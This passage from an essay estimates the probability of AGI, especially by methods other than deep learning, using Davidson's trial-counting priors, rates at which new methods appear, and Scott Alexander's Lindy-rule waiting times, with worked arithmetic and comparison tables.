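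To connect the two definitions, he asked how fast research normally grows. In the United States the effective number of researchers had grown by 4.3% a year since 1930, so he let 4.3% growth in total effort count as one ordinary year. Published AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At that pace each calendar year contains 11/4.3, or about 2.6, ordinary years of trials. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 164 failures and the next 16 years as 41 new attempts:

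41/(299 + 164 + 41) ≈ 8%

Faster growth roughly doubles the estimate, although it also means that researchers have already failed more often.

A third definition, which counts each 1% rise in the compute used for the largest AI system as a trial, gave a probability of 15%. It isn't useful for the strict version of research effort alone, where compute stays fixed, because no trials would ever happen and the chance would be zero. Choosing between researchers and compute as the unit therefore already assumes an answer to the main disagreement.

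All these figures cover AGI by any method, including deep learning. Davidson's overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. It combines the three definitions and allows some chance that AGI is impossible.

### Research outside deep learning

The same arithmetic can be turned on other methods alone, as an illustration. Treat 1956 to 2026 as 70 failed trials, keep one virtual success, and suppose that total research effort outside deep learning grows by 1%, 4.3% or 11% a year for the next ten years. That adds about 2.3, 10 or 25.6 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chances of AGI by another method within the ten years are about 0.6%, 2.6% and 6.5%:

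| First-trial probability | 1% growth a year | 4.3% growth a year | 11% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 17.7% |
| 1/100 | 1.4% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| 1/300 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| 1/1000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 1/3000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

In the table, the starting estimate matters about as much as the expected growth in researchers. Someone who starts at 1/1000 and expects a very large influx of researchers ends up with a slightly lower probability than someone who starts at 1/300 and expects ordinary growth.

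If researchers have so far spent 100,000 years of work on AI outside deep learning, which is a guess, then growth of 1% a year needs about 1,000 full-time researchers. That may be close to the current number. Growth of 11% a year needs 11,000 immediately and 33,000 by the end of the decade. Over the ten years, this larger group would do 19 times as much work as the smaller one and have about ten times the chance of success. A stall in deep learning could free thousands of researchers, so the middle column is probably a better guess than the last one of what would follow.

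Other choices change the result less. Using half a virtual success lowers the central estimate from 2.6% to 2.2%. Counting past failures by effort instead of by year gives about 161 trials instead of 70, if total effort grew from 100 researcher-years to 100,000. That lowers the central estimate from 2.6% to 2.1%.

The first-trial probability of 1/300 is arguably too high here, because Davidson chose it for AGI by *any* route, which is at least as likely as AGI without deep learning. But nobody in 1956 knew that deep learning would become the leading approach, and a forecaster at the time might well have given the other routes more than half of the total probability. Halving the figure to 1/600 gives 1.5% with ordinary growth.

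The table also assumes that deep learning doesn't reach AGI first. If it did, hardly anyone would keep looking for another method. The chance that another method will produce the *first* AGI is therefore lower than these numbers, unless deep learning stalls.

### A new method every eleven years

The mapping project's list includes a category for methods that nobody has thought of yet. The project estimated how often new methods appear by dividing the six other methods on the list by the 65 years that AI had then existed. This gives about a 9% chance each year, or one new method every 11 years. If that rate holds, there is a 62% chance that at least one new method will appear within ten years.

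The project also needed the probability that the new method would work, and it had no good source for one. It suggested using the average for the six existing methods, perhaps with a delay of about 20 years for the new method to mature. With such a delay, nothing invented in the next decade could produce AGI within the decade. Without it, the ten-year chance depends on the probability used. It is 0.9% if one new method in a hundred leads to AGI quickly, and 17% if one in five does.

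The first number is also uncertain. The project's members thought other people might divide the field differently and count half or twice as many methods, which would put the rate between about 5% and 18% a year. Methods also haven't arrived at a steady pace. Neural networks and simulated evolution both go back to the field's first decades, when there were few researchers and nearly everything was new, so the recent rate for wholly new families could be much lower than 9%.

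### Alexander's waiting times

Scott Alexander estimates much shorter waits using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. On Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within five years, in addition to his 25% chance of one as large as the transformer within three.

He defends the rule in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with the example of a geyser. If a sign says that it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an astonishing coincidence. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. In general, someone who comes across a process at a random moment is equally likely to be at any point in its life. If it is a years old, it will end within t years only if more than a/(a + t) of its life has already passed, and the chance of that is

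t/(a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, and 3/(9 + 3) is 25%. Modern deep learning is about 16 years old by his reckoning, and 5.3/(16 + 5.3) is also 25%.

The probability depends on when we start counting. People have been trying to build general intelligence since 1956, and in those 70 years no other method has succeeded. Counting from 1956, it would take about 23 more years (70/3) to reach a 25% chance of success. Alexander gets short waits because he counts from the latest big success, but the next success he predicts need not be AGI.

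Alexander's formula is a special case of Davidson's. With one virtual success, Davidson's gives m/(N − 1 + n + m), which becomes Alexander's m/(n + m) when N is 1. Davidson's denominator has 299 extra years, which represent the knowledge that ambitious projects are usually hard. Davidson objects to the waiting-time rule because it leaves out this kind of knowledge. A building that has stood for a month will probably not fall down in the next month, because most buildings last for decades, but the rule gives even odds that it will. Someone using the rule in 2018 would also have given even odds that an advance as large as the transformer would arrive within a year.

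The rule has some predictive value. In 1983, when multilayer networks were 16 years old, it would have given a 37% chance that the next landmark on Alexander's list was at least 27 years away. That landmark, modern deep learning, arrived 27 years later. Alexander answers the worry that the easiest discoveries go first by arguing that fields also gain researchers, and that the two effects usually leave the time between advances about the same. He expects advances in AI to come faster than that, because its workforce has grown so fast and AI systems will soon add to it.

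Most of the disagreement between the rules disappears once one looks at what each is predicting:

| Basis for the estimate | Event | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability of 1/300, ordinary growth | AGI by a method other than deep learning | 2.6% |
| Waiting time since 1956 | AGI by a method other than deep learning | 12.5% |
| Waiting time since 2010 | an advance as large as deep learning | 38% |
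| Waiting time since 2017 | an advance as large as the transformer | 53% |
| Six methods in 65 years | a new method, whether or not it works | 62% |

Every landmark on Alexander's list is a step in the history of neural networks, so the next landmark could easily be one too. To use his figures here, we have to multiply them by the chance that the advance lies outside deep learning and by the chance that it leads to AGI soon. If those chances were 10% and 20%, the 38% would fall to under 1%.

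### Objections to counting trials

Using a year as the unit for a trial is arbitrary. This is a serious fault in Laplace's version, but Davidson's avoids it by fixing the chance of success over a long period and then calculating the chance per trial. If the illustration for other methods used months instead, the first-trial probability would drop to about 1/3,600 and there would be 840 failures, but the ten-year chance with ordinary growth would still be 2.6%.

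Giving every trial the same chance is also unrealistic. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because later researchers needed the earlier ones' results. Davidson tried versions in which AGI requires several achievements, in any order or one after another. When he kept the chance of success in the first century the same, these versions agreed with the simple one to within a factor of two after about 50 years.

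They agree because they don't assume anything about how many achievements are still missing. The model allows for the possibility that only one remains. If three independent achievements were known to remain, even Laplace's very optimistic rule would have given less than a 1% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. People who think that other methods still need to solve vision, language and common sense separately should therefore give a probability well below those in the table.

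Dependence between researchers causes a different problem. The model does update on failures, but it counts a 1% rise in effort as a full trial even if all the researchers repeat an approach that has already failed. It should count growth in *different* attempts, but there are no figures for that.

Davidson's examples are harder to defend as comparisons for AGI without deep learning than for AGI in general. They are goals that a field wanted to reach by any method that worked. Here one method is already working very well, and the question is whether a different one will also reach AGI. Attempts to build fast computers without silicon, or fusion reactors other than tokamaks, might be closer comparisons. A good list of such attempts could give a base rate well above or below 1/300.

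A more important problem is that these methods use only the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet, so they can't distinguish a field close to success from one that is stuck. Davidson deliberately left out everything people know about what AI systems can do. He calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his 8% estimate for 2036 should drop to 4.6%. That now looks much too low as a probability of AGI by any method, given that deep learning systems already do much of the routine work of AI research.

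For other methods, most of the evidence missing from this estimate would lower it. No system outside deep learning has anything close to general ability, so success in the next few years is very unlikely. Ruling out success in the next five years lowers the ten-year chance with ordinary growth from 2.6% to 1.3%. Adding a 40% starting probability that some necessary tool doesn't exist yet lowers it to about 0.7%.

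Given cheap compute and more research, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* would have gone as high as 25% for AGI within ten years. Raising the probability from 2.6% to 25% requires evidence that is about 12 times more likely if another method is within reach than if it isn't. The existence of the human brain provides little of that evidence, even for people who share Byrnes's expectation of AGI within 5 to 25 years, because everyone already knew about it in 1956. The evidence has to be something the person in isolation would not have foreseen.

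Two developments might qualify. A small laboratory can now afford a human lifetime's worth of compute, and AI systems may soon do research themselves. If these developments raised total effort outside deep learning a hundredfold within ten years, the formula would count 107 new trials and give a chance of about 22%. But the calculation would treat every one of those researcher-years as equal to a person's, and it would not adjust for how many of them went into the same few ideas.
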